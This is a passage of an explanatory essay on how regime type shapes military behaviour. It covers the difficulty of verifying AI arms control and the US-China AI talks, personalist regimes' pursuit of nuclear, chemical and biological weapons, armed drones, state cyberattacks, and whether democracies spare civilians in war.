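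Satellites later made agreements easier by making it possible to count missile silos and submarines under construction. This was enough to verify the limits the two countries agreed to in 1972, while submarines on patrol stayed hidden. Such conditions have been unusual. Coe and Vaynman attribute the lack of controls in the three arms races they examined to this trade-off, and those races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

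### Why AI is hard to inspect

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that arms control is hardest when civilian and military versions of a technology look alike and the technology is used throughout the economy. Advanced AI has both features. A data centre can use the same chips to train a chatbot one month and a system for choosing military targets the next. *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) adds that AI abilities are hard to measure and change very quickly.

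A trained model is also a computer file, which its owner can copy, hide or alter. An inspector might test one version without knowing that the army had installed another the next day. A thorough inspection would require access to the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with the weights can run the model or search for inputs that fool it. Unlike a missile inspection, such an inspection could therefore give the inspector a working copy of what he inspected.

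Computing power is easier to monitor. Training the most capable models takes many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, and large data centres are visible from space. Two governments could plausibly verify a limit on the size of training runs. They would have much more trouble verifying how an army uses a finished model, since running one takes far less equipment than training it.

AI may also expose weapons that a closed state relies on keeping hidden. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how drones and software that combines data from many sensors could track mobile missile launchers, while sensors in narrow seas could detect submarines. This visibility can increase the danger, because a nuclear state that can no longer hide these weapons may fear losing them in a surprise attack and feel pressure to fire first. The article's central prediction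 is that states confident they can retaliate will be more careful about giving AI a role in nuclear forces. The article acknowledges that there is little evidence yet, because militaries have barely begun to do this.

### Where the US–China talks stand

In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Talks on AI resumed under Donald Trump in May 2026, and that September Chinese and American officials held what Beijing called their first AI dialogue, as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

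Huxiu (虎嗅网), a Chinese business site, summarised a CNN story published just before that meeting in *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026). An American military analyst had reportedly used an AI chatbot that spring to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst checked the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment. If the account is accurate, a chatbot's error nearly led the United States to use force against a Chinese ship.

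Trump and Xi met in Washington later in September. They made no formal AI agreement at the summit, according to *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported that the two governments then announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and said they would sign a memorandum on preventing military crises. Huxiu's article noted that they had not settled what would count as a serious incident or who would decide.

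In November, before another meeting in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced AI models before release. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

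After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the commitment both as human involvement in "any military decisions" and as human involvement before any "major military operation". The second version is narrower and could leave out a drone strike or a cyberattack. Neither government can easily check the other's compliance, because a system that waits for an officer's approval may look the same from outside as one that does not.

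The talks also face the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials have defended the talks partly because the meetings give Washington insight into Beijing's AI advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can see this argument too, which gives them a reason to reveal less. The United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting.

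A channel for communicating about incidents requires less trust than inspections, since both countries benefit from knowing that a dangerous event was an accident, but it only works if officials answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Officials who need Xi's approval before they speak may be slow to respond in a crisis, and the purges have given them more reason to wait.

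## Which regimes acquire new weapons and launch cyberattacks

A government has to start developing a powerful weapon years before it can use it, and its reasons may have little to do with attacking anyone. Researchers long found that whether a state was a democracy or an autocracy barely affected whether it tried to build nuclear weapons. Elected governments in Britain, France, India and Israel built them, while most dictators never tried. Researchers find a much clearer pattern when they separate personalist rulers from other autocrats.

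### Why a personalist ruler might want a bomb

An army strong enough to repel an invasion could also overthrow its ruler, but an army organised to prevent coups fights badly. Way and Weeks (2014) argue in *Making It Personal* that nuclear weapons offer a solution for a ruler who fears both invasion and his own generals. A nuclear programme gives new military power to scientists, who are much less able than soldiers to seize power. A finished bomb may deter an invasion. It may also discourage foreign governments from trying to topple him covertly, because they could not be sure who would end up with the weapons.

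A personalist dictator has fewer people to persuade if he wants to pursue nuclear weapons. A nuclear programme takes money from other uses for many years and can bring sanctions, so in most governments some minister, general or party faction will object. North Korea kept funding its programme through the famine of the 1990s.

Way and Weeks add that personalist dictators are often narcissists who see a bomb as proof of their greatness. This part of their argument is harder to test, because biographers tend to look for narcissism in men they already regard as tyrants. Leaders who once took part in a rebellion against their own state are also significantly more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, perhaps because they value independence and do not trust allies to protect them.

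Events since 2003 have probably strengthened the motive. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear programme in December 2003. In 2011 NATO aircraft supported a rebellion against him, and rebels killed him that October. Saddam Hussein had also ended Iraq's programme long before the invasion that led to his execution. According to the Wilson Center's *Nuclear Weapons in International Politics*, the fate of these two dictators may have given other authoritarian leaders a personal interest in keeping their programmes. In March 2011, North Korea's foreign ministry publicly called Libya's disarmament a tactic for making the country easier to invade.

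### How much more often they try

Way and Weeks describe their test in full in a 2012 draft of *Making it Personal*. For each year from 1946 to 2009, they recorded which of the world's countries were pursuing a nuclear weapon, dropping each country once it had one. For most of the period, they measured personalism with the eight yes-or-no questions that Weeks had used to study disputes.

Historians disagree about when a government's interest in nuclear weapons becomes a serious effort to get them, so Way and Weeks ran every test on two sets of dates. Sonali Singh and Way's set includes Egypt and Libya among the states that pursued the bomb. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke's set leaves those two out but includes Sweden and Yugoslavia.

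Way and Weeks also left out some controls that earlier researchers had used, including disputes. Personalist rulers start more disputes, and a country with many disputes has more reason to want nuclear weapons, so controlling for disputes can distort the estimated effect of personalism. Controlling for trade can cause the same problem in studies of democracy and peace. Way and Weeks instead measured danger by the number of a country's neighbours, which a ruler can rarely change. When they added disputes and rivalries as a check, the effect of personalism remained.

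| | Singh and Way's dates | Jo and Gartzke's dates |
|---|---|---|
| Share of years spent pursuing a bomb, personalist regimes | 7% | 5.4% |
| Share of years spent pursuing a bomb, all other regimes | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Odds ratio, simplest model | 11 | 25 |
| Odds ratio, with economic controls and without the smallest economies | 5 | 6 |
| Yearly chance of starting a programme, relative to other regimes | 2.5 to 3.0 times | 2.4 to 3.2 times |

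The odds ratios of 11 and 25 are unreliable measures of the size of the effect. The raw rates differ only by a factor of two to three. The models also account for how long a country has gone without a programme. This predicts pursuit so well that including it moves the other ratios further from 1. The ratios fall by at least half when Way and Weeks add economic data. Way and Weeks attribute almost all of the fall to missing observations, mainly from the years after 2000, when Libya and North Korea were both pursuing the bomb. A few years in two countries therefore have a large influence on the estimate. Even the ratio of 5 has a plausible range of about 1.2 to 20.

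The last row is the most useful because it compares only how often programmes begin, not how long they last. The first two rows count years of pursuit, so slow programmes weigh more heavily in them, and Libya alone contributes more than thirty years. Personalist regimes still begin programmes between two and three times as often as other regimes. However, there were only 17 starts by one set of dates and 15 by the other, and in the simplest models the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

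Way and Weeks also removed North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya from the data one at a time. The result held each time, so it does not depend on any one of these countries, but it might depend on two or three of them together.

Other autocracies did not clearly differ from democracies in how often they pursued nuclear weapons. Earlier researchers found no link between regime type and the pursuit of nuclear weapons because they grouped autocracies like Libya with ones like Mexico under its ruling party, which made the average autocracy look much like the average democracy.

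### Wanting a bomb and building one

Personalist rulers who start nuclear programmes often fail to finish them. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, Hymans counts 17 dedicated attempts to build a bomb. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded when he wrote, and Iran's was still under way. South Africa took 5 years, Pakistan 18 and North Korea 29, an average of 17. Even with that variation, the longer average is surprising, because the science was no longer secret and most of the later states had already run a research reactor, which the first ones had not.

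Hymans argues that poor management has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Building a bomb takes thousands of people years of careful work, and they do it best when their leaders respect their professional judgement. In what he calls *neo-patrimonial* states, where officials depend on a ruler's favour more than on rules, leaders interfere, set impossible deadlines and promote flatterers. He wrote in The Diplomat (2012) that such states had made most of the attempts to build a bomb since about 1970. He accepted that export controls and inspections had also slowed the spread in recent years.

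The idea overlaps with personalism, but a personalist ruler can command an efficient bureaucracy. Way and Weeks give Stalin's Soviet Union as an example. Matthew Fuhrmann, reviewing Hymans's book in McAllister, Chase and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (2013), calls the same government neo-patrimonial. He considers it a problem for the theory because the Soviet Union built a bomb faster than any country except the United States. Hymans answers that Soviet leaders left their nuclear scientists alone. Spies also gave the Soviets the design of the American plutonium bomb.

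If scholars can classify Stalin's government either way, the theory is hard to refute. However, Fuhrmann also lists the ten states in Hymans's data that score low on an index of government capacity. Four of them built a bomb (China, India, Pakistan and North Korea), compared with six of the seven states that did not score low. The exception, South Korea, gave up under American pressure rather than through poor management.

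These success rates suggest how much incompetence might offset ambition. If personalist regimes start three times as many programmes as other regimes, but succeed 40% of the time rather than 86%, they will get the bomb about 1.4 times as often over the same number of years. This estimate is rough, because the low-capacity group includes democratic India and leaves out Stalin. Still, it implies that a personalist regime's extra risk of getting the bomb is much smaller than its extra risk of trying to get it.

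Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer studied Iraq and Libya through documents and interviews with people who had lived and worked under the two regimes. She found less interference than Hymans's theory implies and a great deal of neglect. Her article *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (Good Authority, 2016) describes Libyan laboratories that stood empty when the programme was supposed to be growing. Some staff stayed away because the commute was too long, and others took second jobs because their pay was low. Egyptian staff effectively went on strike in 1977, when Libya and Egypt were fighting.

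Iraq's nuclear programme was better run than Libya's, but its leaders hid major failures and delays from Saddam. He realised that his scientists were not telling him everything, but he had no institution that could audit them. Mao had the same reporting problem with harvests, except that Saddam knew about his. Neither Saddam nor Gaddafi had a realistic idea of how long a bomb would take.

Braut-Hegghammer attributes the difference between the two countries to how each ruler weakened his state. Saddam split Iraq's institutions into competing parts, while Gaddafi dismantled Libya's. She also argues that neither man made the bomb his first priority. Saddam invaded Kuwait in 1990 at a sensitive moment for the programme, and the defeat that followed ended it. According to a summary of one of her talks by the Vienna research centre VCDNP, she concludes more broadly that a personalist leader can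 build a bomb only if he has a robust state.

Scholars disagree about how close Iraq came to building a nuclear weapon. Braut-Hegghammer thinks it was dangerously near a breakthrough in 1991, while Hymans thinks it was never close. Gaurav Kampani, another reviewer in McAllister and colleagues, doubts that Saddam's interference was the main problem in either case. Saddam mostly left the scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, yet they made little progress. Kampani blames a domineering chief scientist who insisted on an unproven method of enriching uranium, along with a shortage of skilled workers and weak industry. He also asks why the same state was able to produce chemical weapons, biological weapons and ballistic missiles. The most likely reason is that those are easier to make. If so, poor management is less of a barrier to weapons that need fewer people and less precise engineering.

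A failed weapons programme can still provoke an attack, because other governments usually cannot tell that a secret programme is failing. Iraq's nuclear programme led Israel to bomb a reactor there in 1981, long before the American invasion of 2003.

### States that stop short of a bomb

Nearly thirty states have at some time had equipment that could produce the explosive material for a nuclear weapon, a capacity researchers call *nuclear latency*. Only a third as many have built a weapon. A latent state might deter enemies without having any warheads, because an attack could push it to build them.

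In *When personalism matters* (2024), Yu Bin Kim tested whether nuclear latency makes states more aggressive. (He is not the Kim who studied military regimes and territorial rivalry.) He used directed pairs of states from 1945 to 2000 and counted a state as latent if it had no nuclear weapons but had at least a laboratory for enriching uranium or separating plutonium.

In a typical pair of states, latency raised the yearly chance that one would start a dispute with the other from 1.5 in 10,000 to 2.1 in 10,000. A state with these odds against each of 149 others would start a dispute about every 32 years if it were latent, instead of every 45. Latent states were also less often the targets of disputes, so their leaders had some reason to feel protected.

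Kim found that personalist regimes were more likely to become latent. The model estimated the probability for a typical state at 9.9% with a personalist regime and 5.3% without one. Personalist regimes also tend to start disputes, and they were even more belligerent once they had the technology. Kim's explanation is that nobody challenges a dictator who believes his laboratories protect him. An earlier study found that hawkish leaders of latent states started no more disputes than dovish ones, but Kim argues that a leader's hawkishness matters most where no one can block his decisions.

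The evidence for this combined effect is weaker than for the two separate ones. The combined effect is distinguishable from zero only in regimes that score above about 0.66 on the personalism index, and even then only at the 90% confidence level. In one of Kim's additional checks, it narrowly missed even that level. It is also possible that a ruler who expects trouble both builds an enrichment plant and starts a conflict, in which case latency did not cause the conflict. Kim's fixed-effects model cannot rule this out, because threats change over time.

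### Chemical and biological weapons

A regime that fears enemies inside the country may want different weapons from one that fears foreign attack. A ruler cannot sensibly use a nuclear weapon on a rebellious town of his own, but he can use gas, as Saddam did against Iraqi Kurds. Gregory Koblentz, an American specialist on biological weapons, argues that chemical and biological weapons can defend leaders against internal threats, and Way and Weeks cite his work on Iraq to support their own account. This motive may not be limited to one-man rule. In the 1980s South Africa's white minority government, which was not personalist but did not answer to most of the population, ran a secret programme that worked on crowd-control agents and poisons for assassinations.

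Democracies have made these weapons too. The United States had a biological weapons programme until President Nixon ended it in 1969, and it did not finish destroying its chemical weapons until July 2023. Eight states have declared stockpiles under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997: the United States, Russia, India, Albania, Libya, Iraq, Syria and one that the inspectors' organisation does not name, widely understood to be South Korea. Albania's and Iraq's stocks dated from dictatorships that had already fallen. India had an elected government and a free press, but it kept its chemical weapons secret and denied having any until it declared them.

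Eight declarations are too few for statistics, and they leave out states that never joined the treaty or lied when they did. Horowitz and Narang (2014), in *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?*, collected broader data on which states pursued and possessed each kind of weapon. They found that governments tended to seek nuclear, chemical and biological weapons together rather than as substitutes. Those that built a nuclear weapon then lost interest in the other two kinds, and some gave them up. If that is right, personalist regimes that want a nuclear weapon are probably also seeking chemical and biological weapons, which they have a better chance of getting.

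Other researchers dispute the data. *Do states treat chemical and biological weapons* (2021), a chapter of a dissertation that calls the "poor man's atomic bomb" a myth, retests the idea on a rebuilt list of programmes. An earlier chapter treats Horowitz and Narang's list as a case of threat inflation. Anyone listing secret programmes has to rely partly on what intelligence agencies allege. A list compiled from American statements in early 2003 would have included active Iraqi chemical and biological programmes that did not exist. Governments make more of these accusations against their enemies than against their friends, so a list of suspected programmes may exaggerate how many belong to dictatorships. The declared stockpiles and known historical programmes support only the conclusion that both democracies and autocracies have made these weapons and that protecting a regime from its own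 population was a motive for some of them.

### Armed drones

Drones are cheap enough for many states to buy, so researchers have more cases to study. In *Droning On* (2017), Matthew Fuhrmann and Michael Horowitz found that states with territorial disputes or a terrorism problem were more likely to acquire drones, and that technical capacity mattered more for the most advanced models. They argued that both democracies and autocracies have reasons to want drones, which let an elected leader use force without risking pilots' lives and let an autocrat rely on fewer soldiers, who might refuse orders or turn on him.

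*Who's Prone to Drone?* (2022), by Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Fuhrmann, covers the spread of armed drones from 1994 to 2019. Before 2011, regime type made no significant difference to which states pursued or obtained them. From 2011, as the market grew, autocracies became significantly more likely to do both.

Supply changed mainly because China began to export armed drones. The United States had sold them to very few countries, partly because it had agreed with other governments in 1987 to limit sales of missiles and large unmanned aircraft. China was not a member of that agreement, and its customers included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt. Many autocracies presumably wanted armed drones before 2011 but could not get them. A lack of interest and a lack of suppliers look the same in data on who owns a weapon, so the earlier finding that regime type did not matter was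 weak evidence of what autocrats wanted.

This also limits what the nuclear results can predict about newer technologies. Incompetence mainly slows the spread of weapons that a state must build for itself. A personalist ruler who would mismanage a laboratory for thirty years can still import a finished drone in months, along with foreign technicians to maintain it.

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, are harder to count than drones. Israel has had one since the 1990s, the Harpy, a small aircraft that circles until it detects a radar and then dives into it. Israel sold it to both China and India. Harpy owners would be fairly easy to list, but on many newer drones the autonomy is software that the owner can add, remove or switch off between missions. Counting who owns such drones would therefore not show which governments let them choose targets.

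### Do democracies launch fewer cyberattacks?

A state can deny a cyberattack more easily than an invasion and can launch one without risking soldiers. If fear of punishment at home keeps leaders from starting conflicts, it should restrain them less from launching cyberattacks, because the public may never learn who was responsible. In the formula for the value of fighting, both the cost of the operation and the leader's loss from failure are close to zero.

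The two main statistical studies seem to disagree about whether democracies are less likely to launch cyberattacks. *Democracy and cyberconflict* (Hunter, Albert and colleagues, 2022) examined 143 states from 2005 to 2013 and found that those with more democratic institutions sponsored fewer attacks. *Deciphering the implications of state-sponsored cyber operations for IR theory* (Hedgecock, 2021) found that democracies were as likely as autocracies to launch an operation in a given year, although they launched fewer of them. It also found differences among autocracies, but personalism, which predicts ordinary military disputes, was not a significant predictor of cyber operations.

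The findings can be reconciled by distinguishing whether a state launches cyberattacks in a given year from how many it launches. For example, a democracy and an autocracy might each be active in six years out of ten, with the democracy launching one operation in each active year and the autocracy launching five. They would be equally likely to attack in a given year, but over the decade the democracy would launch 6 operations and the autocracy 30. Together, the findings suggest that democratic institutions may limit how much a government uses cyberattacks without keeping it from using them at all.

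Hedgecock's result on personalism is a problem for any theory that explains aggression by the absence of a domestic audience. She reads it as suggestive evidence that institutions do not restrain cyber operations the way they are supposed to restrain conventional attacks. This is consistent with the secrecy of cyber operations. A party committee that could remove its leader for losing a war has little reason to remove him for a failed attempt to read foreign emails, so he is about as free to try as a personalist ruler.

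### Attacks that nobody reports

Hunter and colleagues took their data on cyberattacks from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that tracks publicly known operations. An operation gets onto such a list only if someone discovers it, identifies who was responsible and publishes the result. Most of the companies that do this work are American or have mainly Western customers, so they may be slower to look for American or British operations, or to publish what they find.

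Even a moderate difference in reporting can make two states that behave alike look very different. Suppose a democracy and an autocracy each launch 20 cyber operations a year, and each operation has a 10% chance of becoming public if the democracy launched it and 40% if the autocracy did. A list of publicly known operations would then include about 2 by the democracy and 8 by the autocracy, making the autocracy look four times as aggressive.

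Recording only whether a state launched any operation that year reduces the distortion for very active states. If the democracy and the autocracy each launched 20 operations, the chance that at least one would become public is 88% for the democracy and almost 100% for the autocracy. But if each launched only two, the chances would be 19% and 64%, and the yes-or-no measure would distort the comparison almost as much as the count does.

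There is good evidence that public databases miss many American cyber operations. In 2013 The Washington Post reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that American intelligence agencies had carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, far more than public databases list for that year. The same leak revealed that British intelligence had broken into Belgacom, a Belgian telephone company, and without it researchers would probably have recorded neither the American total nor the Belgacom break-in.

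The public record of cyberattacks also depends on what victims choose to disclose. Elsewhere in her dissertation, Hedgecock argues that because it is hard to prove who was behind an attack, the target government has more control over when to disclose it and how much to reveal. It may stay silent to avoid pressure to retaliate or to protect its relations with an ally. Democracies have many allies, so such silence probably keeps more of their operations out of the record.

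Some gaps hide autocracies' operations instead. Security companies write mostly about threats to paying customers, so they report less on governments that break into the phones of exiles, journalists and activists. Attackers can also leave false clues. The Russian hackers who disrupted the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics planted evidence pointing to North Korea. Blaming one autocracy for another's attack would mislead a study of different kinds of autocracy, though it would not affect a comparison of autocracies with democracies.

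On balance, the missing data weaken the case that democracies are more restrained. If lists leave out more democratic operations than autocratic ones, that bias could explain why Hunter and colleagues, and Hedgecock when she counted operations, found democracies more restrained. Hedgecock also found that democracies are just as likely as autocracies to launch at least one operation in a given year. That result is harder to attribute to missing data, because the bias would have made democracies look less likely to launch one. The finding that personalism has no effect is less certain. By the Council on Foreign Relations' count, China, Russia, Iran and North Korea account for more than three-quarters of suspected operations, so any comparison among autocracies depends heavily on how a researcher classifies those four.

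Newer records should allow better tests. Hunter and colleagues' data end in 2013, before the United States first brought criminal charges against another state's military hackers in 2014 and Russian hackers cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in 2015. The European Repository of Cyber Incidents covers attacks since 2000 and records who attributed each one and on what basis, so researchers can check whether a difference between regimes persists when they leave out attributions by rival governments.

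Attackers also differ in how careful they are, which better records of who attacked would not show. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges and which journalists traced to the United States and Israel, escaped and infected tens of thousands of other computers. It did them little harm because its designers had written it to do damage only when it found a particular arrangement of industrial equipment. NotPetya, which Russian military intelligence released through Ukrainian accounting software in June 2017, had no comparable limit and disabled hospitals, ports and factories in many countries. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. NotPetya spread partly through a tool the US National Security Agency had built to exploit a flaw in Windows. The agency had kept the flaw secret for years and warned Microsoft only after losing control of the tool.

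## Weak rights protections and harm to civilians

A government that tortures prisoners and jails its critics is willing to use violence against people who cannot stop it. The legal scholar William Burke-White argued in 2004 that states which systematically abuse their own citizens are the most likely to attack other states. If he is right, a poor human rights record is a useful warning of aggression, because outsiders can usually see political imprisonment more easily than a leader's plans.

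### Why abuse at home might lead to violence abroad

The most common explanation is that leaders who arrest or kill opponents at home may come to see force as the normal way to settle foreign disputes too. Political scientists call this *normative transfer*.

Without courts or a free press, civilians could be at greater risk whatever the leader's habits. If no judge can stop an operation and no newspaper can report it, officials can bomb a village or gas a town without answering for it. This explanation predicts only how a state will behave once it is fighting, while the habit explanation also predicts that it will start more fights.

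Tools that a state develops to control its own people can also spread to other countries. Police in Xinjiang, in western China, have used cameras made by the Chinese company Hikvision to watch the region's Uyghur minority, and the company sells its cameras around the world.

Governments may also use repression to prepare for war. Hummel (2014) argues in *Repression and International Conflict* that crushing dissent removes people who might obstruct a war and shows enemies that the government is ready to use force.

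Abuse would be a poor guide to aggression if the link between them had other explanations. A government with hostile neighbours may jail suspected traitors and also get into more disputes, without either causing the other. Caprioli and Trumbore (2003) point out in *Ethnic Discrimination and Interstate Violence* that discrimination can also lead to war without any aggressive plan. A persecuted minority may rebel, and the rebellion may draw in neighbouring states.

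### Human rights records and interstate disputes

In *The Human Rights Peace*, Sobek, Abouharb and Ingram (2006) studied all pairs of states from 1980 to 2001. They found that conflict was less likely when both governments respected human rights, even after accounting for democracy and its effect on rights. This finding is about pairs in which both governments respect rights, so it doesn't show that a government that respects rights is more peaceful towards an abusive one.

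In *Human Rights Rogues in Interstate Disputes, 1980–2001*, Caprioli and Trumbore (2006) scored individual states on an index that combined ethnic discrimination, discrimination against women, and violations of *personal integrity rights*, which protect people from torture, killing, disappearance and political imprisonment. States with bad records were more likely than others to become involved in militarized disputes, including violent ones, though a state can become involved by being attacked.

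In *Shared Human Rights Norms and Military Conflict*, Peterson and Graham (2011) studied which states started conflicts from 1981 to 2001. A state was more likely to start a conflict with another state when their human rights records differed widely. Two states with good records were the least likely to fight, and two abusive states were also relatively peaceful, though somewhat less so. A habit of using violence at home cannot alone explain this pattern, since two violent governments would then fight each other most. Two governments that jail dissidents may have fewer reasons to quarrel, because neither is likely to criticise the other or shelter its exiles. Some conflicts involving abusive states may also start when other states attack them, as when democracies choose to fight personalist regimes.

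The political scientist Charli Carpenter compared these three lines of research in *The Constructivist Peace* (2012) and warned that they used different, imperfect measures of human rights. She still thought they challenged the usual account of the democratic peace, because respect for rights may prevent more wars than elections do.

Hummel's master's report gives a rough idea of how large the effect might be. She studied 166 countries from 1976 to 2004, using a five-point scale of repression. At 1, torture and political murder are almost unknown, and at 5 every citizen risks imprisonment, torture or death. With all her controls, each extra point raised a state's odds of starting a dispute the following year by 18%, and regime type made no significant difference. At 18% per point, moving from 1 to 5 would roughly double the odds (1.18⁴ ≈ 1.9). If a state at 1 had a 20% chance of starting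 a dispute the following year, a state at 5 would have a chance of about 33%.

However, Hummel's data include 1,212 yearly observations of states that started disputes and only 154 of states that were targets. She attributes the gap to alliances that attacked a single target, but most disputes have one state on each side, so the data probably count many targets as initiators. Her estimate for taking part in a dispute in either role avoids this problem but is much weaker. Each point raised the odds by 6%, or about 26% across the whole scale, and the difference could be due to chance.

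There is stronger evidence that two governments with good human rights records rarely fight each other than that an abusive government is dangerous to everyone. Sudden changes in repression may predict conflict better than a long record of abuse. Hummel found that increases in repression did not generally predict disputes, but increases to level 4 or 5 did.

### Do democracies spare civilians?

*Covenants Without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco, 2006) examined all wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that regime type explained how many civilians a state deliberately killed. Accountability might be expected to protect civilians, because journalists can report their deaths and voters can object. Signing the Hague or Geneva Conventions, the main treaties on the conduct of war, also made no difference, even for democracies.

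The kind of war mattered much more. States killed significantly more civilians when they fought guerrillas, had expansive aims, fought for a long time, or fought a *war of attrition*, in which each side tries to wear the other down.

Downes (2007), in *Restraint or Propellant?*, studied the same period and found that democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill more than 50,000 noncombatants. In wars of attrition, democracies killed more civilians than they did in other wars, and about as many as autocracies did, or perhaps more. They did not appear to have become more restrained in recent wars.

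Downes argues that states attack civilians out of desperation. As a war drags on, starving or bombing the enemy's civilians offers a way to win without losing more soldiers, and elected leaders have a strong reason to take it because the soldiers' families can vote. His main example is the British naval blockade of Germany in the First World War, which contributed to the deaths of hundreds of thousands of civilians. He also found that, in wars from 1816 to 2003, states that wanted to annex land attacked the people living there because they might later rebel.

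Part of the disagreement between these researchers comes from how they measured killing. In the earlier of his two studies, Downes recorded whether a state had targeted civilians, while Valentino and colleagues estimated how many it had killed. Suppose democracies and autocracies each fight ten wars. The democracies kill 60,000 civilians in each of three wars, the autocracies kill 180,000 in one, and neither group kills any in its other wars. A yes-or-no measure makes the democracies look three times as dangerous, although both groups killed 180,000 people.

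Downes also left out states that he judged unable to kill enemy civilians. Valentino and colleagues included those states and accounted for military power, because they thought that ability was hard to judge objectively. The choice matters because a state without bombers or a navy may spare civilians only because it cannot reach them.

The death counts are uncertain. The Wilson Quarterly's *Victims of War*, a review of Downes's book, notes that nobody knows the civilian losses of the First World War even to the nearest million. It also questions his treating "civilian" and "noncombatant" as synonyms, since army doctors are noncombatants but not civilians, and some civilians fight. These problems make exact comparisons between regimes unreliable, but neither study found that democracies killed fewer civilians.

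Democracies may have shown restraint toward civilians in some wars because those wars were easy to win. In *Targeting Civilians in War*, Downes argues that the United States and its allies could avoid deliberately attacking civilians in the 1991 Gulf War and the 2003 invasion of Iraq because they quickly defeated a much weaker army. These wars give little reason to expect the same restraint in a long war against an equally strong opponent.

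Democracies generally abuse their own citizens less than other states do. Most of the research that Valentino and colleagues cite on this subject associates democracy with less killing and torture at home, although one study found no consistent link with genocide. Hummel cites a finding that only the highest levels of democracy reduce repression, so citizens of a country that has just begun to hold elections may gain little protection.

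### Precision weapons and the case of Yemen

Accurate weapons should let a government that wants to spare civilians do so, but they also let a government hit a target such as a village's well with fewer bombs. Bales and Mutschler argue in *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point* (2026) that democracies tend to use these weapons to spare civilians, while autocracies tend to use them to harm civilians because autocrats do not have to fear elections, courts or reporters.

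The main case is the air war over Yemen, where Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates flew more than 25,000 raids between 2015 and 2022. According to the Yemen Data Project, a monitoring group, more than a third hit civilian sites such as farms, markets and hospitals. The group could not identify 39% of the targets, so the true share could be much higher. Attacks on civilians declined for a time when the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018 increased foreign scrutiny, and rose again after United Nations monitoring weakened.

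The same two air forces also flew in the American-led campaign against Islamic State in Syria, where they used American intelligence and followed American targeting rules. Their strikes in Syria focused more narrowly on military targets. The comparison is useful because the pilots came from the same countries, but the two wars differed in more than who was in charge. The United States and Britain also supplied many of the bombs dropped on Yemen. Democratic allies therefore had some influence over the Yemen campaign, but not enough to prevent the attacks on civilians.

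Israel's bombing of Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023 is the hardest case for Bales and Mutschler's argument. They suggest that Israel tolerated more civilian deaths partly because its democratic institutions had weakened, while acknowledging that Hamas's use of dense urban areas and the trauma of the attack also mattered. This makes their theory hard to refute, because a democracy that does not spare civilians can be treated as an example of democratic decline rather than as evidence against the theory. Downes's account fits the case without this adjustment, since people in Gaza could not vote in Israeli elections, just as German civilians under the blockade could not vote in British ones.

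### Chemical attacks and the atomic bombings

Iraq began using mustard gas against Iranian troops in 1983, during a long war of attrition, and later added nerve agents. On 16 March 1988, Iraqi aircraft gassed Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq that Iranian and Kurdish forces had just captured. The attack killed about 3,000 to 5,000 people, most of them civilians.

Syria's government used the nerve agent sarin in the country's civil war. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. The American government put the death toll at 1,429, though other estimates were much lower. Syria denied responsibility, joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and handed over its declared stocks. In April 2017, sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators held the Syrian government responsible.

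The atomic bombs that the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 killed far more people than the attacks on Halabja and the Damascus suburbs. Estimates of the bombs' death toll by the end of that year range from about 110,000 to 210,000. Even the lowest estimate for Nagasaki alone, about 40,000, is about six times the combined death toll of those two attacks.

The death tolls depend heavily on the weapons used, so they are a poor measure of how ruthless each government was. Saddam Hussein had no atomic bomb, and nobody can know whether he would have used one. The governments differed more than their reasons for attacking did. Each was fighting a long, costly war and wanted to end it or turn it in its favor without losing more of its own soldiers, as Downes's theory predicts.

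The clearest difference is that Iraq and Syria used gas on their own citizens, while the United States used atomic bombs on a foreign enemy. Kurds in Iraq and Syrians in rebel areas could not remove their rulers or take them to court, so the rulers had little to lose by killing them. The Japanese could not punish President Truman either, and most Americans did not want to, since 85% approved of the bombings in an August 1945 Gallup poll.

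Other governments did little to restrain Iraq. American officials gave it intelligence on Iranian positions, knowing it was using gas. A dictator with no domestic critics to fear may still worry about foreign governments, but only if they object to what he does.

### Would voters support a nuclear strike today?

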